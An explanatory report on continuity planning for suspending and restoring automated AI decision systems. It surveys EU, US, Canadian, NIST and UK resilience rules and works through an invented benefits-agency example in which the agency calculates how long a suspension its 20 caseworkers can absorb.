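# Suspending and restoring AI decision systems: continuity requirements for use under stress

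## What it means to be able to suspend and restore an AI system

An automated decision system is software, AI-based or not, that makes a decision or acts on one without a person deciding each case. Banks use such systems to decide loan applications, brokers to place trades, hospitals to raise alerts about patients and public agencies to award benefits. Others steer vehicles. Usually one organisation, the provider, builds or supplies the system, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work.

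A deployer may know a lot about how accurate its AI system is but not know what would happen to the people who depend on it if the system had to stop suddenly. It might have to stop because of a power cut, a newly discovered fault in its decisions, or the loss of the model itself, as with the June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic.

In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 2,400 claims each working day, 15% of them urgent. Its AI system decides them all and could process 6,000 a day. The agency still has 20 trained caseworkers, who form its manual reserve: staff kept trained, authorised and equipped to decide cases without the system. Each can decide 24 claims a day, so together they can decide 480. On an ordinary day, the agency has no reason to think about the gap between that capacity and the 2,400 claims that arrive.

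### Resilience and revocability

Resilience is the ability of a service to continue, or recover in time, when something it depends on fails. Definitions in the AI literature tend to start from the technology. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls AI systems and the ecosystems around them resilient if they withstand unexpected adverse events, or if they keep working through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) assigns preventing failures before deployment to reliability engineering, and recovering from those that still occur to resilience engineering. For a claimant, the service matters more than the technology. The service has been resilient where it matters most if every urgent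 claim still gets a decision in time while the agency's model is down for a week.

Revocability is the practical ability to withdraw a system's authority to decide and have the service go on without it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, similarly argues that a user should be able to end the agent's authority without ending the account, and that doing so should also cancel the agent's credentials and stop any pending action. The benefits agency likewise needs to stop refusals that the system has made but not yet posted.

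Either ability can exist without the other, as a few invented cases show. In the first, the service is resilient but the system is not revocable. A payment company runs its fraud filter on duplicate machines in separate data centres, and the filter has not gone down in four years. Every card payment passes through it, shops have contracts that guarantee an answer within a second, and the analysts who used to check suspicious payments have moved to other jobs. The company then discovers that the filter is rejecting honest customers from one town. It cannot remove the filter without stopping card payments, so it leaves the filter running.

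*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a similar observation by the legal scholar Kolt, that shutting down an AI agent may be impractical where doing so would cause significant economic loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses this concern with a design requirement that a deployment must not create technical or operational dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. The payment company's dependencies are operational. It has the technical means to switch off the filter in a minute, but it is bound by contracts and the team it would need no longer exists.

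A city housing office has the opposite problem. Its manager can switch off the model that sorts emergency repairs with one click, but the requests then collect in a mailbox that nobody reads. Revocability requires both a way to stop the model and a way to continue the service without it, and the office has only the first. The second is easy to overlook because demonstrations tend to show only the stop button. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions keep control of technology they have committed themselves to, describes a hypothetical hospital in the same position, in which an oversight committee can order a suspension but the hospital has no safe way to carry on. Tran also describes the reverse case, a hospital that could easily move to another system but where no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint.

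A system can also be fully revocable without being resilient. At a hypothetical lender, loan officers can take over from the model on any morning, and they have done so twice. But the officers and the model look up applicants in the same database, so when it fails, both stop working.

Tran ranks a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still have the expertise as better evidence that a deployer can withdraw its system than a contractual right to terminate or a list of alternative vendors. That seems right, because a contract can establish that the agency may stop using the system, but how many people get a decision the next day depends on the 20 caseworkers.

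A suspension is a temporary withdrawal of some or all of the system's authority to act. For example, the agency could stop the system from refusing claims but let it keep approving them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes treating permission to operate as a continuing state that a regulator can suspend when a serious incident occurs or the system changes beyond its approved scope. The fallback is whatever takes over during a suspension, which may be people, fixed rules, an older model, another supplier or a queue. Restoration is the controlled return of authority to the system, and it includes repairing what went wrong before and during the suspension.

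The stopped system also needs a safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm, and this is not always "off". *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot supporting a person, which may injure that person if it stops immediately. Holding steady or handing over to a human may be safer. The stoppage of robotaxis in San Francisco in 2025 raised the same issue on public roads. Stopping a benefits system causes harm more slowly, and the harm is easier to overlook because an unpaid claim produces no visible event.

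### Unavailable, or running and wrong

A decision system can fail by ceasing to decide or by deciding wrongly. The first kind of failure is easy to notice. On 28 August 2023, the software that converts incoming flight plans for UK air traffic control could not process a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software, which was conventional and not AI, shut down to avoid the risk of passing unsafe data to controllers. NATS, the air traffic control company that runs it, reports that its engineers and flight plan staff received alerts immediately.

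Two years later, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, while the service as a whole stayed up. The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in user feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its machines greatly increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone badly. The company deployed its fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after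 the bug appeared.

Another case occurred in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated product changes, each affecting a different share of traffic on its own schedule. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of one change, which was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well, which made the tool seem forgetful.

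These were general-purpose assistants whose users could read each answer and compare notes online. People subject to automated decisions are usually worse placed. A claimant who is refused sees one letter and cannot tell from it whether the same fault produced two hundred others that week. The Anthropic cases therefore probably understate how long a system could operate wrongly in a benefits office. A system can also go wrong without a bug. Mishra and colleagues point out that models can "age" quickly when the data they meet drifts from their training data, as when a model trained on one period's slang misreads the next period's. Detecting a problem also has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case, as Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) observe in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*.

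Ordinary backup deals with unavailability, and engineers plan it around two measures. The recovery time objective is the target time for getting a component working again, and the recovery point objective is how much recent work or data, measured in time, may be lost in a recovery. Neither objective covers whether the system's decisions are right, so an agency could meet both with a system that comes back after ten minutes, has lost nothing, and continues to refuse people it should accept.

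The air traffic case shows how this happens even with careful engineering. NATS had a backup system on separate hardware, with its own power and data feeds. The backup took over, "applied the same logic" to the same flight plan, and shut down as well. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. Restarting did not help. A separate inquiry by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*, explains that the offending plan was still at the front of a message queue, so each time the engineers reconnected the software, the queue delivered the plan again and the software shut down again. Both systems were working as designed. NATS called the manufacturer's engineers more than four hours into the incident, and the cycle ended only when they advised moving the plan to a different queue.

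In this case, the repeated fault at least stopped the software. If a model makes wrong decisions, a second copy will keep running and make the same mistakes, and a data backup will preserve the mistaken refusals along with the correct ones. Restoring an older version doesn't help people who have already received refusal letters, but it can prevent further mistakes if that version lacks the fault, which requires someone to work out when the fault began.

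### Why the parts of stress arrive together

Stress means conditions outside normal operation, such as surging demand, changed inputs, failed infrastructure, attack or the loss of a supplier. Several of these often occur at once, and such combinations matter most for planning. An organisation that multiplies the small probability of a system failure by the small probability of a surge in demand underestimates the chance of both happening together if a surge can cause the failure.

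Suppose a large employer in the benefits agency's region closes overnight. Claims rise, and the model is more likely to make mistakes on them because they come from people with long careers and redundancy payments, unlike the claims it learned from. The same closure brings more phone calls, and the obvious people to answer them are the 20 caseworkers who would have to take over if the model were suspended.

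The 2023 air traffic failure followed some of this pattern. Staff could type in flight plans by hand, but the Swanwick control centre had only seven terminals for this because staff normally needed them only to correct the few plans the software rejected. According to the CAA review, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour manually, compared with 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour. Controllers also had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed. NATS told the inquiry that disruption tends to produce more of these changes because airlines look for other routes and departure times. Each change also added to the typing, so the fallback weakened as the day went on. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00.

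It was also a public holiday, which did not cause the software fault but did determine who was on site. The specialist engineer was on call at home and, once remote fixes had failed, needed an hour and a half to get there. The review found that NATS arranged its engineering cover mainly around planned maintenance, which stops on holidays, rather than around the volume of flights. Airlines told the inquiry that it was one of the busiest days of the year for passengers; NATS replied that every day of the summer season is very busy. The inquiry found no safety incidents directly resulting from the failure and credited the staff for that, but more than 700,000 passengers faced delays and cancellations, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

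Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that developers typically build AI for critical infrastructure to handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, whereas a crisis brings cascading failures outside anything in the training data. The AI may then fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. They want people to be able to monitor these systems, interrupt them and take over in time. Their argument draws on crisis research, not measurements of deployed systems, and they acknowledge that stress and overload narrow people's attention and make misjudgements more common. Liu and colleagues point out that the person best able to help at such a moment may be busy elsewhere. A plan that assumes all 20 caseworkers will be free, rested and at their desks is therefore unlikely to match the conditions in which the agency needs them.

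### The order of the work

Each decision in preparing for such a day depends on the one before, so the deployer starts by setting two tolerances. An impact tolerance is the most disruption a service may suffer before the harm to users or the public becomes intolerable. For the benefits agency, it would limit how long claimants can wait. An error tolerance is the largest number of additional wrong decisions the agency may issue before it must suspend the system. The agency needs both because downtime counts against the impact tolerance, while wrong decisions count against the error tolerance.

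Those limits allow the agency to set triggers for suspension, which are conditions, fixed in advance, that cause a suspension or oblige a named person to decide whether to suspend. Without triggers, staff have to argue about thresholds while decision letters go out. During a suspension, the agency needs a fallback large enough to keep the service within its impact tolerance, even if a supplier has withdrawn the model and nobody knows when, or whether, it will return. To restore the system, the agency has to establish that it is fit to decide again, clear the backlog of claims and find the people whose claims the system decided wrongly.

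All of this is conjecture until the agency tests it, preferably under conditions as difficult as those it fears. Tran notes that retained staff, tested migrations and service fallbacks may reduce efficiency in the short term. The agency pays its 20 caseworkers to stay in practice even while the system works well without them, and a competitor for the same budget will point that out.

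## What laws and public standards require

Laws, government rules and voluntary standards may require a deployer to be able to stop its AI system or carry on without it. Laws bind everyone they cover and carry penalties. The rules that governments issue for their own departments affect a private company only if it sells to those departments. Voluntary standards become binding only when a law or contract refers to them.

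The laws and standards that apply depend on where the deployer uses the system, what the system decides, when that type of system first went on sale, whether the deployer has altered it and what industry the deployer is in. For example, a bank must also follow financial resilience rules, and a trading firm must also follow rules on kill switches. Bills on emergency shutdown create no duties until a legislature passes them.

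### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

For a deployer in Europe, the main binding text is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as judging eligibility for public benefits or creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are, or are a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I. If a provider concludes that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, it must document that assessment before selling the system. A careful buyer would ask to see the assessment.

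The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. As of October 2026, Articles 14, 15, 20 and 26, which matter most for suspension, do not yet apply.

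Many systems will not have to comply even on those dates, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then only once their design changes significantly. If a single unit has been sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt on these terms. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

Suppose the benefits agency in the example is in an EU country and uses a system first sold in 2025. If the system's design stays the same, the agency has until August 2030 to comply, two years and eight months after the main date. A private lender with an equally old and unchanged credit model has no deadline.

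If a fault forces the provider to redesign the model after December 2027, the redesigned system may come under the full Act, including the conformity assessment that a new system needs. The agency might then have to wait for the assessment as well as the repair before restoring the system. The Omnibus sets no numerical threshold for a significant change, so the agency should ask the provider in advance which repairs would count as one.

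Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in motor vehicles, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. Sector laws are supposed to cover the substance of the rest. For machinery, the European Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's design rules, including Articles 14 and 15, and several of the provider's duties, but they do not have to include Articles 20 and 26. Any duty on the operator to take an AI-controlled machine out of use will therefore have to come from other law, such as workplace safety law.

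Medical devices remain under the Act, but the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where medical device law gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. It can do this for Articles 14, 15 and 20, which bind providers, but not for Article 26, so a hospital's duty to suspend a high-risk device would remain.

### What providers must build and correct

In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts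 it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue, for example, that an immediate stop is inappropriate for a fraud filter on which every card payment depends. The article also does not define the safe state. For the benefits agency, a provider might build a button that freezes every claim, which would satisfy an engineer but leave people with urgent claims without money. The agency would do better to specify in its contract that a stop holds back unposted refusals and sends urgent claims to the caseworkers. Article 14 allows this because the provider can identify oversight measures for the deployer to put in place.

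The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is more relevant to continued operation. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, both their own and those of their surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" makes both measures optional, so a provider could meet the requirement in some other way.

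The term "fail-safe" also refers to stopping. Recital 75 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but add no duties to it. On this reading, only the backup plans in Article 15 would keep anything running, and they cover the system rather than the service. A backup would not help if it shared the main system's fault, as the one at NATS did.

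After the sale, Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform deployers. The provider chooses among these remedies. A deployer can therefore lose a system because the law required the provider to act, and the article sets no minimum notice and does not require the provider to supply a substitute.

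The Omnibus strengthens some duties between companies in the supply chain. A provider that builds on another company's model must have a written agreement with that company covering the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement helps the provider investigate a fault, but it does not guarantee that the model will remain available.

### When a deployer must suspend

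Article 26 (European Union, 2024) makes deployers themselves responsible for suspending high-risk systems. They must monitor each system according to its instructions for use. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, "without undue delay", inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. When they identify a serious incident, they must notify the provider immediately, and then others in the supply chain and the authorities.

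The threshold in Article 26 is fairly low, since a deployer needs reason to suspect a risk, not proof of harm. But it is also vague. Any system that decides 2,400 claims a day gets some of them wrong, and the article doesn't establish how many additional errors amount to a risk of the relevant kind. If the agency's caseworkers find a dozen doubtful refusals in a week, one lawyer could advise immediate suspension and another could advise more checking. This is partly why the agency needs its own error tolerance.

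The duty to suspend in Article 26 also doesn't limit how long a suspension may last or set conditions for switching the system back on. If the agency suspends its system within the hour, informs everyone it should and sends all new claims to its 20 caseworkers, it has done what the article asks. But 2,400 claims arrive each working day and the caseworkers can decide only 480, so the number of undecided claims grows by 1,920 a day.

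The agency would report to its national authority even if its supplier answered to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act. The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That supervision covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. A continuity plan should therefore name the right authority and give its contact details.

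A stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it or fears the consequences. The Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. At the benefits agency, this should mean that a supervisor on duty can stop refusals without first seeking permission from the department that pays for the system. She also needs to see enough recent decisions to judge whether something has gone wrong, and to know where claims will go after she stops the refusals.

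A more general training duty already applies, but the Omnibus has weakened it. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to make informed decisions about AI. Under the amended Article 4, they only have to take measures that support its development, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An agency could therefore comply with Article 4 even if nobody on the night shift could interpret the system's error report.

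Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally forbids deployers of remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border uses are exempt. There is no comparable minimum for the number of people a benefits agency must keep ready to decide claims by hand.

If the agency used a general-purpose AI assistant to decide claims as a fallback during a suspension, it could become the provider of a new high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the design duties in addition to its own. The company behind the assistant would then have to provide technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the agency could have a provider's responsibilities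 but little of the information needed to meet them.

### Rules that governments set for themselves

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, instructs US federal agencies on AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, a person's access to government services. A system can be high-impact even if an official reviews each decision. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its minimum risk practices.

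Those practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and training for operators. Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that they followed them. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it, so an accurate system may have to stop because nobody completed its impact assessment. Separately, the memorandum requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue a badly performing system until it complies, and to stop using it altogether if proper mitigation is impossible.

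Agencies must also provide a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only when practicable and consistent with their existing practices. The memorandum does not explain what makes a discontinuation safe. Small pilots of limited duration are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet certain conditions, including letting people opt in or out when possible. A pilot can gradually become the normal way of working, and it then needs the safeguards from which it was exempt.

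An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify each waiver annually and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Despite these controls, the second ground for a waiver could reward poor preparation. An agency that has dismissed its reserve of staff who can do the work manually can argue more convincingly than a prepared one that stopping its system would obstruct critical work.

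M-25-21 comes closest to a continuity requirement in its impact assessment, in which agencies are to compare the AI's expected benefits with existing processes and consider the effects of using or not using it. If the benefits agency were a US federal body and took this seriously, it would have to estimate what happened to claimants on a day without the system, though it would not have to keep staff available for such a day. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate, but each person has to come forward. The memorandum does not require an agency to search for everyone a faulty system refused.

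M-25-21 replaced an earlier memorandum, M-24-10, and a later one could replace it, so an agency should check OMB's current list before relying on M-25-21's terms.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, which had to comply with its original version by 1 April 2020. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions at any point in the process. This includes systems that only prepare an assessment for an official, which a definition limited to decisions made without a person would exclude.

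Before putting a system into production, a department must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers determine the system's impact level, and Appendix C of the directive sets requirements for each level. According to the law firm Osler, these may include contingency plans and backup systems in case the automated system becomes unavailable. Osler also notes that the department, not its supplier, must comply. A department has to repeat the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes, so its continuity duties may change.

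This is the most explicit continuity requirement in the texts considered here. Its effect depends on how a department understands "unavailable". The word plainly covers a power cut. It should also cover a system the department deliberately stopped, because the people waiting for decisions are in the same position either way. However, a system that keeps issuing wrong decisions is still available, so a contingency plan written only for outages would not take effect. Osler's summary also gives no minimum number of cases the backup must handle and no maximum length of interruption.

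*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists contingency planning among the challenges and risks. In a consultation on that review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed aligning the contingency planning requirement with the terminology of its security policy, which would make it easier for a department to include its AI system in ordinary continuity planning. The Secretariat proposed further amendments in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). A department therefore needs to look up its impact level in the current edition of Appendix C.

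### Voluntary standards

Any organisation, in any country, can choose to adopt the NIST framework. One of its outcomes, MANAGE 2.4, is that an organisation has mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and that responsibilities for doing so are assigned and understood. A stop button alone would not achieve this outcome. MANAGE 2.4 sets no threshold or deadline for acting.

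Other parts of the framework deal with what happens afterward. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from third parties, and MANAGE 4.1 includes recovery in the plans for monitoring a deployed system. A deployer that adopts only MANAGE 2.4 could, like the city housing office, deactivate the system with no arrangement for the work that follows.

In the EU, a provider that follows a voluntary harmonised standard published in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. These standards could eventually define "as resilient as possible" in more measurable terms. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published guidelines on human oversight and on robustness, the latter with a section on redundancy and backup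 plans. Operators of industrial equipment can also consult guidance on AI in operational technology.

### Stopping and continuing compared

These texts support the hypothesis that stopping an AI system is regulated more explicitly than continuing afterwards. In the EU, providers must build a means of stopping and deployers must suspend a risky system, but backup plans are only an optional way to achieve robustness. US memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to discontinue non-compliant AI but not to keep a fallback. Canada's directive is the clearest exception to this pattern, and NIST's voluntary framework is a partial one. Rules on returning a system to service are even more limited. M-25-21 links resumption to compliance, and Article 20 of the EU AI Act obliges providers to correct their systems, but neither requires the deployer to clear a backlog or reopen past decisions.

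This imbalance has a reasonable defence. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and such laws usually focus on getting dangerous products out of use. Deployers may still have continuity duties under other laws. Benefits law, for example, may set a deadline for an agency to pay people, whatever tools it uses, and a bank may have continuity duties under rules that never mention AI.

But the division leaves the deployer to connect rules written by different people for different purposes. The benefits agency's AI lawyer may confirm that it can suspend the system at once, and its benefits lawyer may confirm that urgent claims have a statutory deadline. Someone still has to notice that 20 caseworkers are expected to meet that deadline without the system. None of the texts in the table limits how long the service may remain disrupted.

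| Duty | Addressee | Status | Stopping | Continuing | Restoring | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Providers | Binding law; applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Yes, in a safe state | No | No | None |
| AI Act, Article 15: robustness | Providers | Same as Article 14 | Partly, through optional fail-safe plans | Partly, through optional backup plans | No | None |
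| AI Act, Article 20: corrective action | Providers | Same as Article 14 | Yes, by disabling, withdrawal or recall | No | Partly, by correcting the system | Action must be immediate; no limit on disruption |
| AI Act, Article 26: suspension of use | Deployers | Same as Article 14 | Yes | No | No | Notice without undue delay; no limit on disruption |
| M-25-21: discontinuing high-impact AI | US federal agencies | Government rule, issued April 2025 | Yes | No | Partly, through compliance before resumption and individual appeals | 365 days to document the minimum practices; no limit on disruption |
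| Canada's directive: contingency requirement | Canadian federal departments | Government rule; depends on impact level | No | Yes, if the system is unavailable | No | None |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4: deactivation | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary | Yes | No; see GOVERN 6.2 for third-party failures | No; see MANAGE 4.1 for recovery | None |

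## Setting the disruption and error that can be tolerated

AI law leaves deployers to decide how much disruption is too much. UK financial regulation offers a method. Since 31 March 2022, banks, insurers and certain other financial firms have had to identify their most important services and set an impact tolerance for each. Two regulators enforce the rules: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England and supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is responsible for protecting customers and markets. Their rules do not bind a benefits agency, but it can use the method, which would work for any service and any technology.

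### Naming the service and who depends on it

The method starts with the service rather than the software. The PRA defines a business service by the outcome it delivers to an identifiable user outside the firm. Its response to comments on the draft rules, *Operational resilience* (2021), gives the example of a bank that lists its cash machines as an important service. If customers can get cash in another way, "access to cash" may be a better name. A bank that sets out to protect access to cash may consider its counters as well as spare machines.

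The benefits agency should likewise set a tolerance for deciding claims, not for running its model. It then has to work out who would suffer from a disruption. The FCA's handbook chapter of rules, *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, tells firms to consider how many clients a disruption could affect, how much money those clients could lose and whether any are especially vulnerable. *Operational resilience*, guidance the FCA issued before the rules took full effect, reports that a few firms left services off their lists because they believed customers could go to a competitor during an outage. The PRA generally advises against assuming this, and benefits claimants have no competitor to go to.

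Harm also grows with time, often unevenly. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), a scale for insurers, describes an inconvenience as a short-term effect with no adverse financial impact. Few late benefits decisions would fit this description, because people tend to claim when they are short of money. One claimant may have nothing to eat on the second day, while another with savings may get through the first week but miss a rent payment in the third.

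### Choosing the limit

The PRA suggests that a firm imagine an outage of a certain length and judge whether the consequences would be tolerable. If so, the firm imagines longer outages until it reaches one that would be intolerable, and sets its tolerance just short of that length. Officials at the benefits agency might conclude that most claimants could manage for two weeks but that many would then fall behind on rent. They therefore set the longest acceptable wait at ten working days for ordinary claims and one working day for urgent ones. These limits are invented, and "day" means a working day in the rest of the example.

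The PRA expects firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when they set the tolerance, although some firms asked for a more risk-based approach. A claimant runs out of food on the same day whether the agency has had a fire or its supplier has gone bankrupt. The agency should use probability to decide how much to spend on prevention, but not to estimate how long people can wait.

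Every UK tolerance must include a length of time or a point in time, such as the end of the day. Two respondents told the PRA that this could turn setting tolerances into a mere compliance exercise, because time is not always the best measure of disruption. The PRA kept the requirement, partly for consistency, but encourages firms to add other measures where appropriate, such as the volume of interrupted transactions or a minimum percentage of normal capacity.

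A limit on how long each claimant waits would suit the agency better than a limit on downtime, because it takes account of the work caseworkers would do while the system is suspended. They would still decide a fifth of the usual number of claims, so the service would never stop completely.

### How long the agency can manage without its system

The agency can convert the longest acceptable wait into the longest acceptable suspension. Let L be the number of claims that arrive each day, m the number caseworkers can decide each day, T the length of the suspension in days and W the longest acceptable wait. Assume that no claims are waiting when the suspension starts, that claims arrive evenly and that caseworkers take the oldest claim first.

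After T days, the caseworkers have decided mT claims. L claims arrive each day, so these are the claims from the first mT/L days. The oldest undecided claim arrived just after that, so it has waited T − mT/L days, or (1 − m/L)T.

No other claim waits longer, provided the restarted system decides more than L claims a day. During the suspension, the wait of the oldest claim grows because each day adds a full day of waiting while the caseworkers clear only part of a day's arrivals. After the restart, the system clears more than a day's arrivals every day, so the wait shrinks. Setting (1 − m/L)T equal to W gives the limit:

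T = W/(1 − m/L)

For the agency, m/L is 480/2,400, or 0.2, so each day of suspension adds 0.8 days to the longest wait. W is ten days, so the limit is 10/0.8, or 12.5 days. Counting the claims gives the same limit. In 12.5 days, the caseworkers decide 6,000 claims, which is everything that arrived in the first 2.5 days, so the next claim in the queue has waited ten days.

By then, 24,000 claims are undecided. The restarted system can process 6,000 claims a day, but 2,400 new ones arrive daily, so the backlog falls by 3,600 a day and clears in about 6.7 days. Claimants therefore face delays for about 19 days in total. The agency may also need a limit on the backlog. If its offices could not handle the calls and visits from more than 15,000 waiting claimants, it would have to restart the system after about 7.8 days, when the longest wait was only just over six days.

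The assumption of an empty queue also matters because PRA tolerances concern the impact of a single disruption, not how often disruptions occur. If the agency suspends the system for ten days, runs it for two and then must suspend it again, the oldest claim has already waited five days when the second suspension starts, so that suspension can last only 6.25 days, half the usual limit.

Taking claims in order is fair in one sense, but it makes urgent claims wait as long as any other. If urgent claims must be decided within one day, they start to miss that limit after 1/0.8, or 1.25, days of suspension. The agency could instead decide the 360 urgent claims first each day. This would take 15 of the 20 caseworkers and keep urgent claims within their limit however long the suspension lasted. The other five caseworkers could decide 120 of the day's 2,040 ordinary claims. For those claims, m/L falls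 to about 0.06 and the longest tolerable suspension to about 10.6 days. Protecting the most vulnerable claimants shortens the tolerable suspension for the others by just under two days, which seems a good exchange.

Staff can put urgent claims first only if they can tell which ones are urgent. If the model normally labels them, suspending it removes the labels. Reading all 2,400 daily claims at two minutes each would take 80 hours, the full time of ten caseworkers. The remaining ten could decide only 240 of the 360 urgent claims. A question on the claim form about food, heating and housing would avoid most of this reading, but the agency has to add it before the suspension.

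### Setting targets for the components

The agency next has to map what the service depends on. The FCA's rules require firms to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information each important service needs. The agency's map would include the model, the case database, identity checks, the link to the payment system, and the caseworkers and their desks and logins. It should also show which of these the model and the caseworkers both rely on. Such a map would have shown the lender in the first section that its loan officers depended on the same database as its model.

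The agency can derive a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective for each component from the map and the impact tolerance. The PRA expects firms to set these objectives so that the service stays within its tolerance. The objectives are engineering targets, while the tolerance describes what users can bear, so the agency can meet every target and still breach the tolerance.

A service can exceed its limit even when every repair team meets its own target, because some repairs have to wait for others. If a flood destroys the agency's machine room, engineers might have three days to restore the database, five for the model and four for the payment link. The model needs the database and the payment link needs the model, so the teams have to work one after another. If each team takes all its allotted time, the service returns after 12 days, beyond the limit of 10.6 days.

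Another is the work that remains after recovery. The FCA points out that a firm usually still has transactions to process once its service is running again, so firms commonly set recovery time objectives well within their impact tolerances. At the benefits agency, payment might take two days after a decision. If the officials meant their ten-day limit to run until the claimant was paid, the decision would have to come within eight days, and the limit on a suspension would fall from 10.6 days to 8.5. Those 8.5 days would have to include finding the fault, testing the repair and approving the restart.

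Lost data can cause a less obvious breach. With a recovery point objective of half a day, the agency accepts that it may lose up to 1,200 newly submitted claims. The database may be restored on time without them, and the people who sent them will keep waiting for decisions on claims the agency no longer has. The agency should aim to lose almost no incoming claims, for example by storing a copy of each submission elsewhere.

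A supplier's promised recovery time needs the same scrutiny. Under the UK rules, a firm remains responsible for staying within its tolerance even if a third party causes the failure. An organisation that deploys a supplier's model is similarly responsible to its users, who have no contract with the supplier.

### How UK firms have applied the method

Firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions. Before the deadline, the FCA saw a wide range of tolerances, with little explanation of when harm became intolerable. Most firms had used time as their only measure.

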